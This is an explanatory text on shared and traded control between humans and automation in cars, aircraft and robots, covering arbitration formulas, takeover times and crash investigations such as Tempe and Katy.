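In the car-following strategy that Hajnorouzi and colleagues calculated, the automation overrides the driver when the risk is high, so only one of them sets the car's acceleration at any moment. A person and a machine can also act on the same control together, with a computer averaging their commands or a motor pushing on the wheel or stick the person is holding. In a third arrangement, called limit protection, the machine intervenes only when the vehicle is about to cross a boundary.

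### Averaging two commands

In blending, a computer takes a weighted average of the person's command and the machine's, and sends the result to the vehicle or robot:

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_machine

Here u is a command such as a steering angle, and α is the machine's share of the authority. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. With α = 0.5, if the driver steers 4 degrees left and the machine's command is 6 degrees left, the car steers 5 degrees left, which is probably fine.

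Averaging goes wrong when there are two good answers with a bad one between them. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left to go round it, and the machine's command is 10 degrees right. Counting left as negative, and with α = 0.5,

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

The car drives straight into an obstacle that either party would have avoided alone.

Other values of α don't help much. If the car has to steer at least 8 degrees to clear the obstacle, it passes on the left when α is 0.1 or less, passes on the right when α is 0.9 or more, and crashes at any value in between. Blending therefore works only if the two plans agree or one party has nearly all the authority.

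Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, tested a fixed average of human and machine commands. Twelve people used hand-held controllers to make a small robot arm pick up, place and stack objects, while an AI model generated its own commands for the arm. People succeeded in 83% of trials when working alone, but in only 10% when a computer gave their commands and the model's equal weight throughout.

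### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), the person and a motor both apply force to the same wheel or stick. For a steering wheel at angle θ, the torques from the driver, the motor and the road add up:

Iθ″ + bθ′ = τ_driver + τ_motor + τ_road

I is the wheel's inertia, b is its friction, θ′ is its speed of turning and θ″ its acceleration.

A simple guidance motor behaves like a spring. It pulls the wheel towards a target angle θ_m with a torque of K_m(θ_m − θ), where K_m is its stiffness, the torque it applies for each degree of difference. The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, with stiffness K_d and target θ_d. Leaving out the road's torque, the wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

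θ = (K_d θ_d + K_m θ_m)/(K_d + K_m)

This is the blending formula again, with α = K_m/(K_d + K_m), so the relative stiffness of the driver and motor determines how much authority each has. If they are equally stiff in the obstacle example, the wheel stays straight and the car still crashes.

The difference is that the driver can feel the wheel resisting and tense both arms in response. A driver who becomes nine times as stiff as the motor reduces α to 0.1, and the wheel turns 8 degrees left. In effect, the driver can change α without pressing a button or waiting for a computer to work out what is wrong. A very stiff motor takes this option away, while a very weak one is easy to overpower but gives little help.

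### Stepping in at a limit

With limit protection, the machine intervenes only when a person's commands would take the vehicle past a boundary. Fly-by-wire airliners have such limits because computers already relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, an Airbus's computers limit the bank to 67 degrees and the load on the aircraft to 2.5 g (two and a half times its weight), however far the pilot moves the stick. Pilots can override Boeing's traditional limits. On the 777, the control wheel resists once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

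With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the limits allow, without having to find the edge of a stall by feel. Supporters of soft limits answer that a pilot may have good reason to risk damaging the aircraft. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of a long dive at about 5 g. The aircraft was badly bent but landed safely. A 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, although limits on bank and stalling might have prevented the dive.

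Both kinds of limit depend on correct measurements. In the 737 MAX crashes, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it wrong readings.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to keep the jet from flying into the ground. Its computer predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

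The system has to calculate the last safe moment afresh for each dive. In a 5 g pull, one g goes to supporting the jet's weight and about four bend its path upwards. At 250 metres per second (about 560 mph), the path is roughly an arc of radius

R = V²/4g = 250²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,600 metres

A jet levelling out from a dive at angle γ loses R(1 − cos γ) of height. That is about 210 metres for a 30-degree dive and 470 metres for a 45-degree one, plus any height it loses while rolling upright.

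Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up with a comfortable margin would interfere with their work and give them a reason to switch it off.

The Air Force had stopped the programme in the 1990s. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed it from 2003, found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft were caused by pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than by combat or mechanical failure. In later tests, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

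One of Auto GCAS's early saves in service involved a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The system pulled the jet out less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

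Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory says 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying into terrain and that the system could prevent 98% of those crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system. The saves are stronger evidence than the 98% estimate because each was a real flight heading for the ground.

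### Working out what the person wants

Arbitration, the rule that decides how much each input counts, can be very simple. A designer can fix α in advance, switch control at set points, or divide the motion, for example by having the person position a robot's hand while the machine sets its angle. Other rules change α continuously. Farhadi and colleagues describe some that base it on the distance to obstacles, and others that treat the person and robot as players in a game, each with its own objective. Commonly, designers give the machine more authority as its estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain.

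Suppose a robot arm could reach for either of two cups, and the software starts by treating them as equally likely goals. The person moves the arm to the left. According to the software's model of human movement, this is four times as likely if the goal is the left cup as it is if the goal is the right cup. The odds in favor of the left cup are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, similar movement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

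*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring the remaining doubt by its entropy. For possible goals with probabilities p, this is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In the example, H is 1 when the cups are equally likely, 0.72 after the first movement and 0.32 after the second. As H falls, the system shifts control from the person towards the machine.

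If the estimate is wrong, the machine pulls towards the wrong cup and the person has to fight it. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) points out that the person usually can't see the estimate, so the pull is hard to explain. The researchers built displays that put a box round the object the robot is heading for, or round every candidate with a confidence score. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan say in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) that if the software misjudges how the person reasons about the robot, its help may come at the wrong time or be too strong. Their method updates its model of the person during the task, but they tested it only in simulation.

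Estimates can also be unstable. In one of Du and colleagues' recordings, the AI model's top estimate of the task changed 24 times, and each change could have sent the arm in a new direction. A filter that gave weight to earlier estimates reduced the number of changes to two, but a filtered estimate takes longer to catch up when the person actually changes their mind.

### When the guess is right but the machine can't do the job

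A machine can identify the goal correctly and still be bad at reaching it. Du and colleagues call the result "over-helping", because the machine takes authority it can't use well. Their remedy was to multiply confidence in the goal, c, by confidence in the machine's ability, r. They also measured disagreement, d, which is 0 when the two commands point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. The machine's share is then

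α = σ(5(cr − 0.4) − d)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To estimate r, the program had the AI model generate four possible movements for the same situation. If they were smooth and similar, r was high.

The table shows the formula's results, with and without the term for ability, for three cases in which the machine's confidence in the goal is 90%.

| Situation | α using the goal alone | α using goal and ability |
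|---|---|---|
| Machine capable (r = 0.9), commands agree | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Machine not capable (r = 0.2), commands agree | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Machine not capable (r = 0.2), commands opposite | 0.82 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the goal-only rule gives four-fifths of the authority to a machine that is moving the wrong way.

In the experiment, the rule that used only the goal succeeded in 44% of trials, about half the rate of people working alone. Adding the measure of ability raised success to 92%, a large and convincing improvement. The advantage over unaided people was smaller and less convincing, at 44 successes against 40 in 48 trials each. Everyone did the unaided trials first, so practice may explain part of it. Participants also rated unaided control slightly higher, though that difference could be chance. A weakness of the ability measure is that a model that makes the same mistake every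 time would look capable.

Designers can also train a neural network to set α. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a 4 mm robot that an operator steers with two magnets, each in its own mechanical arm. The network received video, the robot's distance from the walls and the operator's grip force, and set a separate α for each arm. Before each session, the operator held the controls normally and then as if to override the machine, so the system could tell the two grips apart. The designers capped α at 0.9 so that the operator would keep at least a tenth of the authority.

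Eight people steered the robot through a model of branching blood vessels, on three routes of increasing difficulty. Compared with fixed shares and abrupt switching, the network reduced collisions by up to 76.6% and participants' reported workload by up to 44.4%. These are the largest differences found, and the group was small. The cap also offers limited protection. In the obstacle example, if the driver steers 10 degrees left, α = 0.9 still sends the car 8 degrees right, however firmly the driver holds the wheel.

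### The dispute over sharing and trading

Much of the research on arbitration assumes that sharing control is worthwhile. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate that assumption in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, as they had done in front of students for ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the disagreement.

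Drivers remain responsible when the automation fails, but Abbink expects those who only watch to suffer the lapses of attention and skill that Bainbridge described, and to trust the system too much. Airlines can tolerate these problems because pilots, unlike drivers, are selected, trained and paired, and usually have time to react. Abbink argues that a driver who feels the automation through the wheel learns how it behaves and where its limits are, as a rider does with a horse, and is already steering when it fails.

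Abbink's most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road. He also cites Mulder and colleagues, who found that driver and motor together kept to the lane better than either did alone. He accepts that trading control will be the better choice once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does.

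De Winter replies that sharing control gains very little. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers strayed from the centre by an average of 8.7 cm when steering by hand and 7.4 cm with haptic help. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Drivers get annoyed when the motor steers for one lane while they head for another, and they switch it off. De Winter considers the failure before a curve rare bad luck, and he notes that riding horses is dangerous too.

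His strongest numbers come from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. In some trials the automation steered correctly round a pedestrian, and in others it steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that it would do the right thing in 99% of emergencies and the worst thing in 1%, and calculates the collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

| Arrangement | Expected collisions |
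|---|---|
| Automation steers alone | 10 |
| Sharing with a strong motor | 55 |
| Sharing with a weak motor | 228 |

Shared control does worse than automation alone because the driver often steers badly in an emergency and the motor has to overcome the driver's steering. De Winter adds that automation alone would still do better than shared control if it failed in a quarter of emergencies.

The calculation is a good argument for letting a machine act alone in the last second before a crash. It is a weaker argument about ordinary driving, because it starts when an emergency has already begun and leaves out emergencies that the automation causes. Abbink wants to exclude emergency braking from the debate, arguing that it does what no driver could do in time. De Winter calls this removing an inconvenient counterexample. But emergency braking and Auto GCAS both take control for only a few seconds,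 when the right action is clear, so their success is weak evidence about whether a driver can supervise a car for an hour and then notice that it has missed a motorcycle.

De Winter also suspects that sharing control erodes skill, because people who learn a movement with physical guidance often do worse without it. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea. The researchers divided 48 people into three groups, gave each person 25 practice laps in a racing simulator, and then had everyone drive without help. Scores ran from 0 to 100.

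| Steering help during practice | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0 |
| Full help throughout | 63.4 |
| Help that faded as the driver improved | 86.8 |

The small gap between full help and no help could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that constant help damaged anyone's skill. At full strength, the motor cancelled the driver's torque, so those drivers were feeling the wheel move rather than sharing control of it. The result for fading help suggests that designers could use haptic sharing to build skill, at least over a short period, since the final test came only ten minutes after practice ended.

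Petermeijer thinks both sides picked the evidence that suited them. Like Abbink and colleagues in their 2018 article on shared control, Petermeijer thinks the choice depends mainly on how much warning the driver will get. Trading control suits a motorway in light traffic, and sharing it suits more complicated surroundings, where the automation may fail suddenly. In the most complicated, such as a crowded city centre, manual driving may be necessary. This is a sensible reconciliation, but Petermeijer offers it as a hypothesis, and designers must still judge which approach suits each kind of road.

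Few experiments have directly compared sharing the steering with an automated system and taking over from it completely. In one of Petermeijer's experiments, on a test track, an automated car steered too close to a parked car. Drivers preferred to correct the steering through a shared wheel rather than take over completely, even though they felt the motor pushing against them.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared sharing and trading control in a simulator study of 24 drivers. The car held 50 km/h while the drivers overtook slower traffic on a country road. On every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle without warning. In the trading condition, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation resumed about a second after the driver stopped pushing.

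Drivers who shared control reacted sooner, kept a longer time to collision and needed less peak force. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret, because the researchers identified the driver's first response differently in each arrangement. The longer time to collision doesn't have that problem, and it supports Abbink's view. But the driver and motor pushed against each other about as much in both arrangements, though the researchers had expected a difference.

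The less the drivers and the motor pushed against each other, the more the drivers felt that the car understood them, although it was only following a recorded path. Drivers may therefore trust a smooth motor more than they should.

The experimenters had told the drivers to expect failures, and each drove for only about 14 minutes. That is too short to test one of Petermeijer's worries, that after months of sharing control with the system, drivers may keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention.

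## Handing control from machine to human and back

When a driver and a car trade control, the driver sooner or later has to take over again. Sometimes the software meets something it cannot handle, and sometimes the driver dislikes what it is doing. Any delay uses up road. At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres every second, so a driver who takes three seconds to respond covers

31.3 × 3 ≈ 94 metres

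before touching the brake.

### From the warning to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 mph while its driver reads a message. The software detects a stationary vehicle that it cannot steer around, and it sounds a warning. The takeover then has five stages:

1. **Notice.** The driver hears the warning and realises that it is a request to drive.
2. **Look.** The driver's eyes move from the phone to the road.
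3. **Understand.** The driver works out what is wrong and whether to brake or change lanes, which may mean checking the mirrors.
4. **Act.** The driver puts down the phone, gets hands and feet into position, and brakes or steers.
5. **Stabilise.** The driver brings the car to a safe speed and position.

The stages of taking back control can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while looking up. Much of the delay comes from physical movement. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the warning.

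The system has to warn early enough to cover both the driver's response time and the braking. A car braking fully, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 61 metres to stop from 70 mph. A driver who responds in three seconds therefore needs a warning 155 metres before the obstacle, or about five seconds away at that speed. A driver who takes five seconds to respond needs seven seconds' warning. Earlier reviews of the experiments gave similar figures. One described less than 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another described 10 seconds as adequate.

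### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or the event that called for a takeover, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no need to hurry.

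Some of the studies had compared two conditions directly, and these comparisons show what made the difference:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
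| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration, instead of a light alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, and at 70 mph it equals about 42 metres of travel.

Drivers who have more time to take back control take longer to do so, partly because they use the time to check the mirrors and settle into their seats. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should give drivers enough time instead of aiming for the fastest response. They found no clear effect of age, although people's reactions generally slow as they get older. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious.

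An ordinary driver could be slower than these averages suggest. In most of the studies each person took over several times, and practice made people faster, but a driver on the road might go months without an urgent takeover. The averages also leave out the drivers who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of later work, warns that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators. Crashes also depend more on the slowest responses than on the average.

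### After the first touch

Takeover time doesn't include the last stage, in which the driver gets the car under control. A driver can brake within a second and still brake too hard or swerve into another lane. Researchers now often measure the quality of a takeover as well as its speed. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for example, reports a simulator experiment with nine combinations of traffic and distracting tasks. The experiment recorded reaction times, drivers' ratings of their own takeovers and objective measures of quality.

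Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 short recordings from 364 drivers and kept the 6,206 in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before, so the danger peaked after the driver had taken control.

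Time to collision can go on falling even after the driver starts to brake. For a gap s closing at speed c, it starts to rise only when the driver slows, relative to the car ahead, at a rate greater than

c²/s

When a gap of 30 metres is closing at 5 metres per second, the deceleration rate is 0.8 metres per second every second, which takes only a light touch on the brake. When a gap of 20 metres is closing at 10 metres per second, the rate is 5, which is hard braking. In takeovers that involved braking, time to collision was lowest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the closing conflicts were over within five seconds.

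These figures do not show that the drivers made matters worse. People often take over because a gap is closing, and nobody knows what the system would have done if left on. The recordings came from cars fitted with equipment based on openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, so the drivers may have been more knowledgeable than most. The study does show that a driver's first touch of the brake does not reliably mean the danger has passed. That is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking available while the driver takes over.

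### Cars that promise a warning and cars that do not

Wang and Zhou's drivers were using SAE level 2 systems, so they had to watch the road themselves. A level 2 car may warn its driver, but the driver cannot count on it, whereas a level 3 car has to signal the driver to take over. The difference matters most in the first stage of a takeover, when a level 2 driver may have to notice that the car is failing to slow down, without the attention-getting signal a level 3 driver would receive.

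Average takeover times were 2.14 seconds in the level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers at the higher levels were slower because they had more time, faced less urgent situations and were more often holding something. The comparison therefore doesn't show that level 2 is safer. The level 2 drivers also knew they were in an experiment and probably watched the road more closely than someone on a familiar commute.

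Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system that can drive most of a journey, including turns, junctions and parking. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells drivers never to assume that the car will stop or continue at a junction. If the car cannot steer, it chimes and displays an instruction to take over immediately. But US regulators are investigating crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). As such a system gets better at driving, its driver has less to do besides watch, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

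### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* and in a longer accident report.

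| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but classified her as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and left it to the operator to respond |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
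| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |

The operator steered about a second after looking up, which is fast compared with response times in the takeover experiments. Nearly all the lost time came earlier, while the operator was looking down.

KVIA's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports from the board's meeting that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg. The difference this could have made can be estimated from the car's speed and stopping distance. At 45 mph, the car covered 20 metres a second and needed about 25 metres to stop under full braking. With four seconds' notice, it would have been 80 metres away. An operator with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have used 55 of those metres before braking and stopped just in time. With two seconds' notice, an operator who braked after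 one second would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also criticised Uber, which had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. Uber's software was not allowed to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. The operator therefore had to handle an emergency that the system recognised only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for most people to respond even if they were watching the road.

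Uber had also stopped sending a second operator in each car. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The agency judged that Uber had failed to recognise this risk and guard against it.

### Watching the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. One method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure the driver's torque on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car alerts the driver to apply some. Torque shows that somebody is touching the wheel, but a driver can do that while reading a phone. Another method uses a camera inside the car to estimate where the driver is looking.

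Tesla uses both a cabin camera and the steering wheel to check that drivers are attentive. The camera monitors the driver whenever the system is on, and a warning appears if the driver repeatedly looks away from the road or holds a phone. If the camera does not have a clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver ignores the warnings, they escalate, and eventually the system locks the driver out for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A driver who accumulates five strikeouts is suspended from using the system for a week, but each strikeout expires after three and a half days if the driver does not get another.

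The manual explains this design but gives no measurements of how attentive drivers are with and without it. The takeover experiments provide indirect support, because a driver who puts down a phone after an alert should respond about a second sooner if they then have to take over. But a camera cannot detect whether drivers have understood the scene, and they can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Tesla also forbids devices designed to defeat the monitoring, which suggests that some drivers have tried them.

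The Tempe crash shows that recording a driver isn't enough. Uber's car had a camera pointing at the operator, but the company rarely used the footage to check whether operators were following its rules. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor attention in real time. The NTSB approved of both changes, but Uber couldn't have learned from either one how well a lone driver pays attention when the only check is an automatic alert.

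### What the pedals and the wheel do

Monitoring is meant to ensure that the driver can intervene, but different interventions have different effects. In a Tesla using FSD:

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Presses the brake | FSD switches off |
| Takes over the steering by hand | FSD switches off |
| Presses the right scroll button on the wheel | FSD switches off |
| Presses the accelerator | The driver controls the speed while FSD continues to steer |

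Tesla's manual lists the first three in the table as ways to cancel the system, but not the accelerator. It suggests pressing the accelerator lightly if the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. The table's description of the accelerator comes from an investigator's statement in a criminal complaint, quoted in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*.

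Pressing the accelerator is therefore a partial handover. This is convenient when the driver only wants to go a little faster, but speed and steering depend on each other. To follow a bend of radius R at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of

v²/R

On a tight turn with a radius of 15 metres, a car travelling at 15 mph accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared, which is comfortable. At 30 mph the acceleration is 12 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can provide. If the driver doubles the speed while the software is steering, the car may no longer be able to make the turn.

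Pressing the accelerator overrides some automated systems and switches others off, so Wang and Zhou left it out when they measured how early the driver intervened. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The typical overlap was only 0.08 seconds, so these handovers were nearly immediate.

Handovers can also be accidental. A driver who knocks the wheel might switch off the automated steering, and then nobody is steering until the driver notices. A driver can also press the accelerator believing it is the brake, and when the car speeds up, the natural response is to press harder. On 4 December 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration. It concluded that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal,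 was the likely cause of the reported incidents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

### The crash in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself.

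The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed in daylight at more than 70 mph, on a dry street with a 30 mph limit. The board had not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own investigation.

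Court records give more detail, but they present the prosecution's case, which no court had tested when the records became public. The driver was delivering food and had used FSD on earlier trips that evening without trouble. The driver allegedly pressed the accelerator near a stop sign, and the car rolled through. On the next street, FSD signalled left and began to turn towards the next delivery. The accelerator went down again, the steering wheel moved back to the right, and the car went straight on towards the house. It reached about 73 mph, and nobody touched the brake in the last minute.

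News outlets differ on one detail of these records. Covering Katy News reports that the driver held the pedal fully down for about six seconds, while FOX 26 Houston reports in *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* that the pedal reached 100% within six seconds.

It is unclear why the driver accelerated. The driver remembered putting the car in self-driving mode and then passing out. Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, according to ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Inspectors found no mechanical fault or stuck pedal. Investigators found searches on the driver's phone complaining that FSD was "too timid". Prosecutors treat these as evidence of a deliberate override and have charged the driver with manslaughter.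 The searches make it plausible that the driver was impatient at the stop sign, but they are weaker evidence of why the driver would hold the accelerator down while heading for a house. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla.

The NTSB's finding is good evidence that the software did not set the speed, but it doesn't establish whether the driver or the software turned the wheel. If FSD keeps steering while the driver presses the accelerator, it should have continued the left turn. The driver may have turned the wheel back, or the software may have abandoned a turn that the car was now going too fast to make.

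The finding also leaves open whether a car should accelerate when the driver fully presses the accelerator in such a place. Drivers sometimes need sudden power, for example to get off a railway crossing, and a car that withheld it because of a faulty sensor could kill them. A designer could limit the accelerator only when the car's sensors and map both indicate that the road is about to end. This would be a form of limit protection, with the same risk of acting on a wrong measurement.

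Uber's and Tesla's systems both relied on the person at the moment of greatest danger. In Tempe, Uber's software left the emergency to an operator who was looking at a phone and did almost nothing until the car hit Herzberg. In Katy, Tesla's software gave control of the speed to a driver who was accelerating towards a house and who, by the NTSB's account, pressed the accelerator all the way down. Attention alerts are better suited to the first problem, because they could prompt a distracted driver to look up but would not stop an attentive one from pressing the accelerator.

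Public crash data do not reliably show whether the driver or the automated system was in control when a car crashed. US carmakers have to report a fatal crash if a level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 900 metres in that time. Tesla reported a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026 and listed the system's status as "Verified Engaged". That label does not establish that the system was still in control when the car left the road, as UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* explains.

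### When the car takes control from the driver

A driver normally hands control to FSD by pressing a button on the wheel or touchscreen. In September 2026 Tesla introduced a feature that can take control without the driver requesting it. If the car's software calculates that braking alone will not prevent a collision, the car can also steer around the obstacle. Gear Live (2026) reports that the accelerator then has no effect and that the brake slows the car further without cancelling the manoeuvre. To cancel it, the driver has to turn the wheel hard against the car's steering.

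De Winter's argument for letting automation act alone in an emergency supports this design, since a frightened driver may steer badly. But the feature can also act while somebody is driving by hand, and Electrek warns that the same software has swerved and braked for no reason. In a false alarm, a driver who has learned that the brake switches FSD off would press it and find the car still steering itself. Gear Live reports that, according to Tesla's release notes, the car continues under FSD after the manoeuvre, so somebody who was driving by hand could end up supervising a car that is driving itself.

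## Automation surprise: when the machine does what its operator did not expect

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. A Tesla driver experiences one when they brake during an emergency manoeuvre and find the car still steering itself. An automation surprise can happen even when every part is working, if the operator doesn't know which mode the machine is in.

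The bomber's Formation Stick also had modes, but the pilot chose among them with a selector. Modern machines change some of their modes by themselves. Most research on the effects of these automatic changes concerns airliners.

### How the operator's picture goes wrong

An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route, climb, descend and set engine power. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that surprises were most likely when the system acted without an immediate instruction, the pilot had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and the displays gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

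A pilot might tell a Boeing 737-300 to climb at such a high rate that the aircraft slows down. To keep the speed safe, the system abandons the chosen rate and switches to another climb mode. A few letters change on an instrument, and the pilot may miss them. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered such changes from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays. They might notice, for instance, when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started to descend, which may leave little time to recover.

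The pilot's next input can then have the wrong effect. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode when the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner with a single display for two kinds of descent target, an angle and a vertical speed. An entry of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as one of 2,500 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, which is about 15,200 feet per minute, a 2.5-degree descent loses

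15,200 × tan 2.5° ≈ 660 feet per minute

A pilot who enters the angle in the wrong mode therefore descends almost four times as fast as intended.

Pilots can also change the autopilot's mode by accident. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a captain whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet. The wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Light turbulence hid the change, and the crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet higher.

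In 1990, an aircraft crashed near Bangalore after the pilot selected a lower altitude and triggered a mode change that was easy to miss. Selecting a lower altitude usually just gave the aircraft a new target, but if it was already within 200 feet of its previous target, it also entered a descent mode that set the engines to idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was so close to the earlier target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

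### What airline pilots knew about their own autopilots

Sarter and Woods first surveyed 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 of 887 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

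Sixty-three of the pilots' reports were about the modes for programmed climbs, descents and approaches, and 28 were about mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. One common problem was that a programmed descent would not start unless the pilot had also selected a lower altitude on a separate panel. If the pilot forgot, the aircraft stayed at its cruising height and slowed down.

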